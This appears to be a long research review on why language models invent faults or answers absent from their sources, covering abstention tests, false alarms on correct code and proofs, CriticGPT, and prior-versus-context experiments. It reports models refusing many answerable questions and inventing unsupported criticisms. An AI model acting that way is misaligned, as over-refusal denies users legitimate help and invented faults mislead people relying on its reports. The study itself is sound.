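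A low rate of wrong answers can also hide excessive caution. On single passages, GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. An assistant that behaved this way would rarely invent a con but would often withhold a real one. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. All of these models are now old, and the codes gave them an explicit way to report a gap, which an ordinary request for cons doesn't do.

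### Finding what someone left out

These studies mostly measure what a model writes. *AbsenceBench* tests more directly whether a model can identify what is missing. The model receives a poem, a list of numbers or a set of code changes, followed by a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and has to list the missing lines.

The score combines the share of missing lines that the model lists with the share of its listed lines that really are missing. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. When asked to find added lines instead, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

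One proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its context, can draw on added text but has nothing to draw on where text was removed. Putting a marker in place of each removed line improved scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation.

The kettle reviews pose a somewhat different problem, though. A model has to compare two long texts to find a missing line, but it only has to search the reviews to learn whether anyone complained about the cord. That search is closer to looking for added lines, which these 2025 models did well. Poor scores on *AbsenceBench* therefore don't imply that a model can't recognize reviews without complaints, though they do suggest that explicit markers help, such as a line in the source stating that no reviewer reported a fault.

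### Which explanations these tests favor

Mohammadi's result is strong evidence that failing to notice missing information was not the main cause in his setting. With the added instruction, Claude Haiku answered all the covered parts and made almost no unsupported claims on the uncovered ones under either judge, so it must have been able to tell them apart. Without the instruction, it usually filled the gaps anyway. Forty reviews might still be harder to check than a short reference text, especially for a small model.

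The genre prior best explains what the models invented. Papers are often praised for a novel methodology, and melanoma is a typical diagnosis for a photograph of a mole. These tests do much less to explain why the models filled the gaps at all. Compliance and the genre prior both predict that an instruction to report missing information will help, the first because the instruction makes clear what the user wants, and the second because it makes the request resemble texts in which such reports are common.

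The evidence on reward is weaker. OpenAI's comparison of o3 and GPT-5 is suggestive, but Ahmed and colleagues changed their models' behavior with examples of declining to answer, without changing the reward. A lack of such examples could therefore be enough to produce invented answers.

Most of these tests also asked for facts rather than criticisms. Someone who asks about a visa rule wants an answer from any reliable source, so a model may help by drawing on general knowledge. But a shopper who asks what forty reviewers disliked is asking only about those reviews.

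## Experiments that ask for faults where there are none

If none of the forty reviewers complained about the kettle, any con the assistant lists is a false alarm. Researchers can count false alarms by asking models to judge material known to be faultless. They usually include faulty versions as well, to measure how many real faults the models miss.

Most of these experiments use computer programs or mathematical proofs, which are harder to judge than reviews. A model can tell that nobody mentioned the cord just by reading the reviews, but it has to reason about what the code does to tell that a program works. Some false alarms on code are therefore reasoning errors rather than stock criticism.

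### Correct programs and their buggy twins

Jin and Chen took their pairs of correct and buggy programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three public collections of small Python problems. Five models judged every program under three prompts. Under the first, a model answered only yes or no to whether the code met its written requirement. Under the second, it also gave a short explanation. Under the third, a model that answered no had to explain why and then correct the code.

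The table shows the false-alarm rates on HumanEval's 164 tasks, with the share of buggy programs that each model missed in brackets.

| | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% (2.4%) | 58.5% (0%) | 73.2% (0%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% (2.4%) | 34.1% (1.2%) | 36.0% (0.6%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% (8.5%) | 23.2% (7.3%) | 34.1% (5.5%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% (6.7%) | 31.1% (14.6%) | 48.8% (4.9%) |
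| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% (17.1%) | 86.6% (6.7%) | 84.1% (6.1%) |

GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs when it answered only yes or no, and 120 when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. With the longer prompt, it caught the only four buggy programs it had missed before, but the average of its accuracy on correct programs and its accuracy on buggy ones fell from 86% to 63%. Rejecting every program would score 50% on this measure.

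The other models reacted less, or differently. Gemini and Mistral raised slightly fewer false alarms when they had to explain their answers, though Mistral also missed twice as many bugs. On the 40 QuixBugs tasks, Llama's false-alarm rate rose from 52.5% under the shortest prompt to 77.5% under the longest, and it missed 12 bugs instead of 11.

Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o for its verdict before its explanation, so the request for an explanation, rather than the explanation itself, seems to have led it to reject the code. Two of the three steps in the longest prompt apply only to faulty code, which hints that the code has faults. But GPT-4o's false alarms also more than doubled with the second prompt, which called for an explanation of either verdict. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a verdict with an explanation resembles a code review, and people mostly write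 those to point out problems.

A model that simply read code badly should both raise false alarms and miss bugs. With the short prompt, GPT-4o raised 43 false alarms and missed only four bugs, so poor reading alone is unlikely to explain its errors. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because planted bugs may be easier to spot than natural ones. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, the older GPT-4-turbo judged programs written by people and other models and passed about half of the incorrect ones, so models are evidently not too harsh on all code.

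### What the models objected to

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false alarms by their main complaint. Nearly half (48.2%) alleged an error in the program's logic, often without a checkable example. Another 14.1% faulted the code for not meeting an invented requirement. A further 13.2% alleged a boundary error, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the requirement. The same four complaints were the most common for all five models. Remarks about style or speed were rare, perhaps because the models were asked only whether the code met the requirement.

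The boundary errors most resemble the complaint about the kettle's short cord. Such mistakes are common in real programs, and Jin and Chen suggest that the models may treat this as proof that a given program contains one. This is the genre prior explanation applied to code. The evidence for it is suggestive at best, because nobody compared how often the models reported each kind of bug with how often programmers make it. "Logic error" is also too broad a category to show whether the models kept repeating one familiar complaint.

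The models' verdicts sometimes contradicted their explanations. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare the two and found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own answers, about 2% of them. In 93% of the contradictions, GPT-4o had rejected the code and then described it as correct, which is hard to explain as a misreading of the code. Gemini did the reverse, approving code and then listing faults in it.

A model can correctly reject a program and still name the wrong fault. When GPT-4o rightly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, its explanation described the symptom correctly 98.2% of the time but named the right type of bug only 59.1% of the time. Part of this gap comes from how the bugs are labeled. In one example, a loop that should count every digit of a number stops when the number reaches 12. GPT-4o labeled this as missing logic and the label in the answer key was a wrong value, but a programmer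 could fix the bug from either description.

### Running the proposed fix

When a model rejects a program and offers a corrected version, a computer can test the rejection by running both. Jin and Chen built a filter that does this, using the benchmark's own tests and extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. If the original fails and the fix passes, the filter upholds the rejection. It overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix fails, or if both pass and give the same results, since the fix was then unnecessary. If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice.

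Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false alarms from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, they fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while missed bugs rose from zero to 1.8%. (The starting figure differs slightly from the 73.2% in the table, apparently because it comes from a separate run.)

This result is less impressive than it looks because the filter uses the benchmark's tests, which a correct program should pass anyway. A developer who had such tests could run them on the original program without asking a model. The filter would be most useful where the existing tests are incomplete, but it would also be more likely to let a bug through there, as Jin and Chen acknowledge.

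Unlike code, a kettle review can't be tested by running it. The closest equivalent would be to make the assistant quote the review behind each con and have a program check that the quotation appears in the review. Jin and Chen similarly propose that a model judging code should cite the requirement that the program violates and give an input that makes it fail.

### How many rejections are wrong

A false-alarm rate doesn't tell a programmer how far to trust a rejection. That also depends on how many programs are correct in the first place. If *c* is the share of correct programs, *a* the false-alarm rate and *m* the share of buggy programs that the model misses, then

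share of rejections that are false = *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*)).

Suppose that 90 of 100 programs are correct and GPT-4o judges them at its HumanEval rates.

| | Yes or no | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 23.6 | 65.9 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Share of rejections that are false | 71% | 87% |

In this example, most rejections are wrong with either prompt, even though the model catches nearly every bug. In the experiment itself, half the programs were buggy, so the share of rejections that are wrong would be 21% and 42% with the two prompts. A test set with equal numbers of good and bad programs therefore makes a strict reviewer look more trustworthy than it would be for a team that mostly writes correct code. After the filter, 68% of the rejections in the example would still be wrong, close to the figure for the short prompt.

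The example assumes that real bugs are as easy to catch as the ones in HumanEval. If GPT-4o missed half of them, as GPT-4-turbo did in the other study, over 80% of its rejections would be false even with the short prompt.

The same arithmetic applies to products. An assistant that often invents faults does little harm on a site where nearly every product has real complaints, but much more on a site full of well-liked products, where most of the faults it reports could be invented.

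### Critics that catch more bugs also invent more

The tradeoff between false alarms and missed faults depends partly on how many faults a critique lists. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to control this tradeoff. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to criticize code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in much of that code, so the researchers knew of at least one real fault in each altered sample. Contractors then rated critiques on whether they found the known bug and whether they included invented bugs or nitpicks.

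Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Similarly, an assistant that lists eight cons for a kettle is more likely than one that lists two to mention a real fault, such as a stiff lid, but also more likely to invent one, such as a short cord.

McAleese and colleagues turned this trade into a setting that developers could adjust. CriticGPT wrote 28 candidate critiques, and a program chose the one with the highest value of

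score = reward model's rating + bonus × number of passages criticized.

A larger bonus favored longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also invented more. The researchers didn't know which setting was best for training other models. Human help gave a better tradeoff between catching and inventing bugs than any setting of the bonus. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and often deleted some, produced critiques about as thorough as the model's own but with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. Contractors who worked alone invented fewer bugs than either the model or the assisted contractors, but they also missed more.

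The tradeoff between catching bugs and inventing them also varies between models. CriticGPT caught more bugs and invented fewer than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. The contractors had instructions to favor accurate critiques without nitpicks, so this result suggests that rewarding good criticism can improve both at once.

Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained a planted bug, partly because the researchers expected to learn less from code without serious faults. The model therefore had few chances to learn when to report no faults, like the 2021 review summarizer that was never trained on an empty list of cons. The main tests also used only code with known bugs, so they measured how many faults a critic invents alongside a real one, but not how often it invents one for faultless code.

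### False alarms on correct proofs

Proofs allow a similar test with more recent models. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge proofs that other models had written for Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. Human experts had graded the proofs, and in two of the three collections, a proof counted as correct only if it had received the full seven points.

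The prompt again had a large effect. The researchers compared an open-ended prompt, one with a grading scale and a strict one that required a step-by-step check. The strict prompt made models reject more correct proofs. GPT-5.2 had the largest loss, with its average accuracy across correct and flawed proofs falling by 27.3 percentage points. If it caught as many errors as before, its false-alarm rate rose by about 55 points, since the average gives each type of proof equal weight.

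Naik and colleagues offer an explanation unrelated to stock criticism, which is that a model checking a proof one step at a time may object to a gap that a later part closes. The kettle reviews could cause the same problem if one buyer wrote, "I thought the cord would be too short," and added two sentences later that it reached the counter easily.

They also had an AI agent search for prompts that would help a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-120B, find errors. The search produced twelve prompts, one of which told the model to assume that a proof was incorrect until "absolutely convinced" otherwise. Between them, the twelve prompts led the model to the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, but no single prompt worked on all 137, and individual prompts raised false alarms on up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

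How a developer combines such checks matters as much as how strict each one is. If 16 independent checks each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and one objection were enough to reject a proof, a correct proof would be rejected 56% of the time. Naik and colleagues instead used a revised set of prompts, ran 12 checks and accepted a proof if at least 8 approved it. False alarms fell to 14%, and the model missed 14% of the flawed proofs.

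### Errors in the answer key

Some of these false alarms may be correct objections, since supposedly faultless material can contain real faults.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) rechecked a public collection of 200 proofs in which mathematicians had labeled every step. Of the 42 proofs labeled correct, five were flawed. Four contained a false step, and the fifth left out a necessary part of the argument.

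Tests of code have gaps too. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* checked a benchmark of Java and Python problems before using it and found that empty functions passed all the tests for nine of the Java problems. For another 17, a function that only returned a fixed value passed. Jin and Chen also concede that a written requirement can have more than one reasonable reading, so some of the "invented" requirements in their study may be fair interpretations.

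OpenAI found a similar problem in its own training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT alleged a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly. CriticGPT was evidently finding real faults, unless it was persuading contractors of false ones. But in about three-quarters of the cases where it alleged a problem, the problem was either not real or too minor to matter much.

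Errors in the answer key make false-alarm rates look too high, but they can't explain most of the results on code. Even if 12% of HumanEval's "correct" programs were flawed, the same share as among the 42 proofs, GPT-4o would still have rejected most of the correct ones under the longest prompt.

### What newer models do

The best evidence on a later model comes from Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They took sixteen AI-written proofs, already refereed by mathematicians, of research-level problems and asked GPT-5.5 to list the errors. About 24% of the errors it alleged matched none that the referees had found, and it missed 46% of the errors the referees had found.

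These figures aren't false-alarm rates, because 13 of the 16 proofs were flawed. The three correct proofs are too few to estimate how often GPT-5.5 objects to a proof with no errors. Another GPT-5.5 judge decided which alleged errors matched the referees' reports, which adds some uncertainty.

Barkallah and colleagues then had the model rewrite each proof as a set of small blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and check the blocks separately. The model found 66% of the errors the referees had identified, up from 54%, and the share of unmatched allegations stayed about the same, at 23%. Unlike in a plain step-by-step check, each block states everything the checker needs to know, so the model is less likely to object to something the proof settles elsewhere.

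Naik and colleagues reached a false-alarm rate of 14% on Olympiad proofs, the lowest in a comparison that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those models, given an ordinary prompt, therefore rejected at least 14% of the correct proofs. Rates were lower on other material. Results from Nie and colleagues imply that a single check by GPT-5 mini rejected between 5% and 10% of the official solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and none of the 37 correct proofs in the collection they had relabeled.

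None of these experiments measured false alarms for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. These models should make fewer reasoning errors about code and proofs, but they may still reject correct work when a prompt asks for reasons and repairs. Repeating Jin and Chen's experiment would be an easy way to find out.

### Praise rewritten as criticism

Research papers rarely come with proof that they have no faults, so *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite the strengths listed in human reviews as weaknesses. For example, "the paper is clearly written" became "the paper is unclear." Other models then read each paper with its rewritten list and rated how many of the weaknesses the paper had, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely".

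This is close to giving a model a false verdict and leaving it free to disagree, which Lu and colleagues did not do in their study of review comments. If "not at all" is the right answer and each step away from it counts as one point, the average error was 2.34 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.45 for GPT-4o and 1.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore accepted somewhat more than half of the reversed strengths on a typical list.

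False praise led to even larger errors. When GPT-4o rewrote real weaknesses as strengths, the same three models had errors of 2.98, 3.92 and 3.73 points. If models had a general bias toward criticism, the false weaknesses should have produced the larger errors. Instead, the models seem inclined to accept whatever they are given. The prompt encouraged this by introducing each list as what "reviewers believe" about the paper.

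The test has two problems. First, a reversed strength isn't always false. In an example that Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4o to imitate, "easy to implement" becomes a complaint that the method is trivial, and a reasonable reviewer could hold both opinions. Second, the researchers report no results for genuine weaknesses, so it would be hard to detect a model that ignored the paper and always chose the same answer. Some models may have done this. Nine of the 21 had an average error of 2.99 or 3.00 on the false strengths, which is what a model would get by always answering "mostly yes".

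### When false alarms are worth their price

Jin and Chen point out that a team may reasonably choose the stricter prompt and accept its false alarms where passing a bug is unacceptable. In the example with 90 correct programs out of 100, GPT-4o with the longest prompt raises about 42 more false alarms and catches about 0.25 more bugs. That trade is worthwhile only if a missed bug does more than about 170 times as much harm as a false alarm. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the threshold is about 50 times. Both estimates are rough, because each model missed only four HumanEval bugs with the short prompt.

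A missed bug in software that controls a medical device could easily do that much harm. False alarms are also easier to defend when someone can dismiss them quickly, as the contractors did with CriticGPT's comments. The defense is weaker when other people have to deal with the false alarms, such as the volunteers who investigate invented security reports. It fails for the shopper, who loses little if the assistant overlooks a minor fault in a kettle and has no reason to suspect that the complaint about a short cord is a guess.

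Strict checking also finds real faults that others have missed. Nie and colleagues used their system, OSVerify, to review 11 mathematics papers released by OpenAI and found real mistakes in all of them, though the main results still held after correction. In another paper, it found a mistake that the human authors and twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. These confirmed mistakes don't establish a false-alarm rate, which would also require counting the objections that experts dismissed.

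Nie and colleagues are most concerned with AI systems that produce many attempts at an open problem, few of them valid. False alarms are the worse error here, because a checker that rejects a valid attempt may lose the discovery, while one that passes a flawed attempt wastes some of an expert's time. The researchers therefore limit the false-alarm rate first and then try to reject as many flawed attempts as possible.

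OSVerify does this by separating the search for errors from the judgment of them. The first step looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it. It can flag too many, because a second step takes each alleged error, together with the full solution, and judges whether it is real and serious. With false alarms limited to 5%, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 70.4% of the flawed Putnam solutions this way, compared with 38.4% when it judged each whole solution 16 times and the researchers counted the votes.

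The expert's workload shows what that difference is worth. With the same symbols as before, the number of solutions an expert must read for each valid one found is

1 + (1 − *c*)*m* / (*c*(1 − *a*)).

If 5% of the attempts are valid and the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, the expert reads about 13 solutions per discovery with voting and about 7 with OSVerify.

An assistant could handle the kettle in the same way. It would first list common kettle faults, such as a short cord, a hot exterior and leaks. Then it would search the forty reviews for each fault and drop any that no reviewer mentioned.

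## Experiments that set a model's prior against its context

Searching the reviews for each stock fault helps only if the model gives the reviews more weight than its prior. Researchers usually test this with a document that contradicts what a model learned in training. They ask a question without the document to learn the model's own answer, then ask again with it and see which answer the model gives. For the kettle, the document might be a review complaining that the cord is too long.

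### What tips the balance

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. They changed the answer in each supporting document by slight to absurd amounts. When its own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. Models switched less often when the document's answer was far from their own, or when they had given their own answer a high probability. In one example, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine at 20 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

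Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a film. A single sentence before each question gave a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the false answer 98% to 99% of the time.

The models resisted more if they had answered the question earlier in the conversation, especially when its subject was famous. An explicit instruction about which source to use had an even larger effect. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last two columns come from a separate test with 100 questions and no earlier answer.

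| | Obscure subject, after own answer | Famous subject, after own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

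Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to estimate how strongly a model had learned each fact. The gap between obscure and famous subjects is therefore consistent with stronger priors being harder to override, but famous subjects may also differ in other ways. There is stronger evidence for the effect of the instruction, because the questions and false answers stayed the same when the instruction changed.

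Instructions work less well against a longer, more convincing document. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models whole passages with multiple-choice questions. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 did so 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge. That fell to 33.7% with a plausible contradicting passage and 71.8% with an implausible one, such as one in which a dance party carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. GPT-5.5 did much better against Jeripity Venkata's single sentences, but that prompt also warned that the document might contain errors. The plausible passages also came from datasets in which a question can have several acceptable answers, so switching to the passage's answer wasn't always a mistake.

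Small changes in wording can matter as much as any of this. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 openly available models on prompts containing statements such as "the capital of Poland is London". They then either asked for the capital or had the model complete a sentence such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The wording changed a model's rate of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points.

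Irrelevant text had large but inconsistent effects. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells before the question, the rate at which Pythia 2.8B, an older model, gave the false capital rose from 29% to 93%. The same kind of text made some newer models give the false capital less often, by up to 39 percentage points. A result from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model generally weighs its prior against a source.

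### A silent source gives the model nothing to copy

If a review calls the cord too long, the assistant can repeat its words, but forty reviews that never mention the cord contain nothing about it to repeat. So a model might follow documents that contradict its prior almost every time, because it readily copies a relevant phrase, and still fall back on its prior when the documents contain no such phrase.

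In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations more directly. They took documents that answered a question and removed or replaced the key detail, leaving most of the text unchanged. They told 39 openly available models to answer only from the document, and to reply "I don't know" if it didn't contain the answer.

Nearly all the models were more likely to answer when the document lacked the answer than to abstain when the document contained it. The average rate of answering when the detail was missing ranged from 12% for Olmo 3 7B to about 85% for two small Qwen models. Olmo rarely answered in these cases, but it also abstained on 48% of the questions it could have answered. Gemma 4 31B did better overall, answering 23% of the time when the detail was missing and abstaining 7% of the time when it was present.

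One part of the benchmark used documents containing a false answer and copies of those documents with that answer removed. The published results can be used to compare how the largest model in each of three Qwen generations responded when the document gave a false answer and when it gave no answer, with and without written reasoning before the model's response.

| | Gives the document's false answer: no reasoning | With reasoning | Abstains when the answer is removed: no reasoning | With reasoning |
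|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 47.8% | 48.2% | 68.7% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.3% | 47.2% | 77.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 47.4% | 54.2% | 78.5% | 52.6% |

With reasoning turned on, the models followed a document that contradicted their prior about as often as before, or slightly more often, but they abstained much less often when the document didn't contain the answer. The exception was a smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, which abstained more often. So, at least in this family of models, how a model handles a contradicting document doesn't reliably predict what it will do when the answer is missing.

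The models also followed false answers far less often here than in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, although both prompts told them to rely on the document. A blunt sentence right before a question is probably easier to copy from than a longer passage.

Some findings about documents that contradict a model's prior should also apply to documents that are silent on the point. Instructions matter in both cases, as Mohammadi's pilot also found, although the models Zhang and colleagues tested often answered despite an explicit instruction to abstain. The strength of the prior probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that every model sometimes gave the correct answer after it had been removed from the document, and that in most families larger models did so more often. Those answers most likely came from memory, apart from some lucky guesses. Findings about the plausibility of the document's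 claim don't apply when the document makes no claim.

Jeripity Venkata cites work by Sitao Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models, given extra text, failed to use what they knew in over 60% of cases, whether or not the text was relevant. But a model that doesn't use what it knows won't necessarily decline to answer, since Joren and colleagues found that models declined less often with a source than without one.

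### When a document reports that the answer is unknown

A source can also state that something is absent. If a buyer of the kettle writes "I can't find a single fault," the assistant can copy that sentence as support for an empty list of cons.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested six models on questions that have no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. The models searched a collection of documents before replying, and another model sorted the documents they found into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. The models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all of these documents indicated there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support one.

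The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions. Xie and colleagues grouped the questions after the searches instead of assigning documents at random, so the questions whose searches turned up warnings may also have been easier to recognize as unanswerable. Their category also includes documents that only expressed uncertainty or contradicted something, not just those that said nobody knows.

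They also added ten artificial documents of this kind to the collection for each question. Average abstention on the unanswerable questions rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. An instruction that presented abstention as a valid response raised it to 60.2%. The artificial documents may have ranked too low in the search results for the models to read them, so this test is weak evidence of how a model reacts to a statement it does read.

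Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models found for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. People mostly write down what they know, and reviewers likewise have little reason to list faults a product doesn't have. A developer could count the complaints and add the result to the source, such as "0 of 40 reviewers reported a drawback." To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same favorable reviews with and without that line.

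### Inside the model

Some researchers look for the parts of a model that determine whether it relies on memory or context. Much of this work concerns attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier text to the word the model is about to write.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes separate circuits, or groups of components, for answering from the context and from memory. When a model was answering from memory, multiplying its strongest attention to the context by ten in three layers of the context circuit steered it toward the answer in the context.

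*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found that moving a model's internal activity one way along a single direction makes the model favor the context, and moving it the other way makes it favor memory. This worked better when the model could copy its answer directly from the context. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) similarly found that making a model copy is easier than making it recall. Both results suggest that these methods depend on the context containing something to copy.

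The components may not have fixed roles, either. Fouilhé and colleagues cite evidence that a slightly stronger or weaker conflict can turn a head that favors the context into one that favors memory, or the reverse. In their own tests, the model's preference for one answer or the other became clear only in the second half of its layers.

None of this work appears to have tested a source that omits the point in question, and some of the methods would need changes to do so. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, ranks attention heads by how strongly they favor one of two competing answers. Forty reviews that don't mention the cord supply no competing answer. Researchers could use "none reported" as the competitor to "short cord," but the heads they found might not be the ones that handle contradictions. Stronger attention to forty favorable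 reviews might also produce more praise without removing the invented con. The closest evidence on missing information comes from Ben-Levi and colleagues, whose classifiers detected signs of missing images in two models' internal activity but didn't establish a cause.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding weakens the prior without any need to find where it sits in the model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced it. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding calculates the scores twice, once with the source and once without it, and combines them:

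adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with the source − *a* × score without the source.

The scores without the source reflect the prior and the request, so subtracting them lowers whatever the model would have written anyway. The number *a* sets the strength of the adjustment, and *a* = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

adjusted probability ∝ *p*(with) × (*p*(with) / *p*(without))^*a*,

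where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled so that they add up to 100%. A token gains if the source made it more probable by a larger factor than it did the alternatives.

Shi and colleagues used *a* = 0.5 for summaries and *a* = 1 for contradictions. On questions whose documents contained a swapped answer, the share of answers matching the document rose from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA 30B, an early model without assistant training. It rose only from 73.0% to 77.1% for FLAN-T5 11B, which had already learned to follow instructions.

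News reports of a death usually give the person's age, much as reviews usually list cons. In one example, a model summarizing an article about the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally wrote that "Pat Lally" had died "aged 82," although the article excerpt gives no age. With context-aware decoding, the model left out the age and instead mentioned two of his television series, both of which were in the article.

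Suppose the assistant is about to fill in the kettle's cons and has three options, each treated as a single token. The table shows the result for three sets of reviews, using invented numbers and *a* = 1.

| | Short cord | Stiff lid | None reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without any reviews | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| **A buyer complains about the lid:** ordinary | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Adjusted | 18% | 79% | 3% |
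| **No complaints, and silence favors "none":** ordinary | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Adjusted | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| **No complaints, but buyers praise the lid:** ordinary | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Adjusted | 69% | 26% | 5% |

The adjusted figures come from squaring each probability with the reviews and dividing it by the probability without them. When a buyer complains about the lid, this gives 0.50² / 0.80 = 0.31 for the cord, 0.45² / 0.15 = 1.35 for the lid and 0.05² / 0.05 = 0.05 for "none reported." Dividing each by their total, 1.71, gives 18%, 79% and 3%. The real complaint overtakes the stock one, as intended.

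The adjustment works less well in the second case, where the reviews contain no complaints. The reviews raise the probability of "none reported" from 5% to 15%, and the adjustment raises it to 37%, but the short cord remains the most likely answer. "None reported" would overtake it only if *a* were above about 1.4, which is more than Shi and colleagues used in their main tests.

In the last case, the buyers' praise of the lid has made the model more likely to mention the lid. The adjustment therefore moves probability from the short cord to the stiff lid, which is another invented con. "None reported" stays at 5% because the reviews didn't make it more likely. If the reviews change none of the probabilities, the adjustment has no effect whatever the value of *a*, as Shi and colleagues note. The method can therefore get a model to say that no cons were reported only if the reviews' silence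 about cons already makes that answer somewhat more likely. For the perfect predictor in the slot calculation, the method would raise the chance of an empty slot from 6% to about 17%.

*When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test. It included questions that a model couldn't answer from memory, paired with passages on related subjects that didn't contain the answer. The abstention score, out of 100, rises when a model abstains on these questions and falls when it abstains on others. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B scored 2.2 with ordinary decoding, 2.1 with context-aware decoding and 52.1 with an explicit instruction to abstain when necessary. The prompts for the first two methods didn't include that instruction, so the model probably gave "I don't know" a very low probability with or without the passage, leaving context-aware decoding little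 to amplify.

Kim and colleagues then added a third set of scores, calculated with the instruction to abstain. These scores get more weight when the model seems uncertain both from memory and from the source. The abstention score rose slightly, to 55.5, and the model answered more of the other questions correctly than with the instruction alone. But this wouldn't necessarily help the shopper, because the method is meant to answer from memory when memory seems reliable, and a model may be quite confident that kettles have short cords.

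### What remains untested about the genre prior

These experiments support one premise of the genre prior explanation, that what a model learned in training can override what it reads, and tends to do so more often when the model learned it well. Zhang and colleagues also found that models fill gaps in a source from memory even when the source doesn't contradict what they learned.

The questions in these experiments concern particular facts, such as who directed a film, while a genre prior concerns what is typical of a kind of product, such as kettles. None of the experiments measured whether models invent common complaints more often than rare ones when a source contains no criticism.

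Researchers could test this with three versions of the same forty favorable reviews: one that never mentions the cord, one in which a buyer praises its length, and one with an added line stating that no buyer reported a drawback. If the genre prior determines which con the model invents, praise for the cord should make the model invent complaints about a short cord less often and the next most typical complaint, such as a hot exterior, more often. The added line should remove most invented cons, because few writers would follow such a statement with a list of faults. If the model still listed a fault after that line, compliance with the request would be a better explanation than the prior.

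## Records from deployed systems

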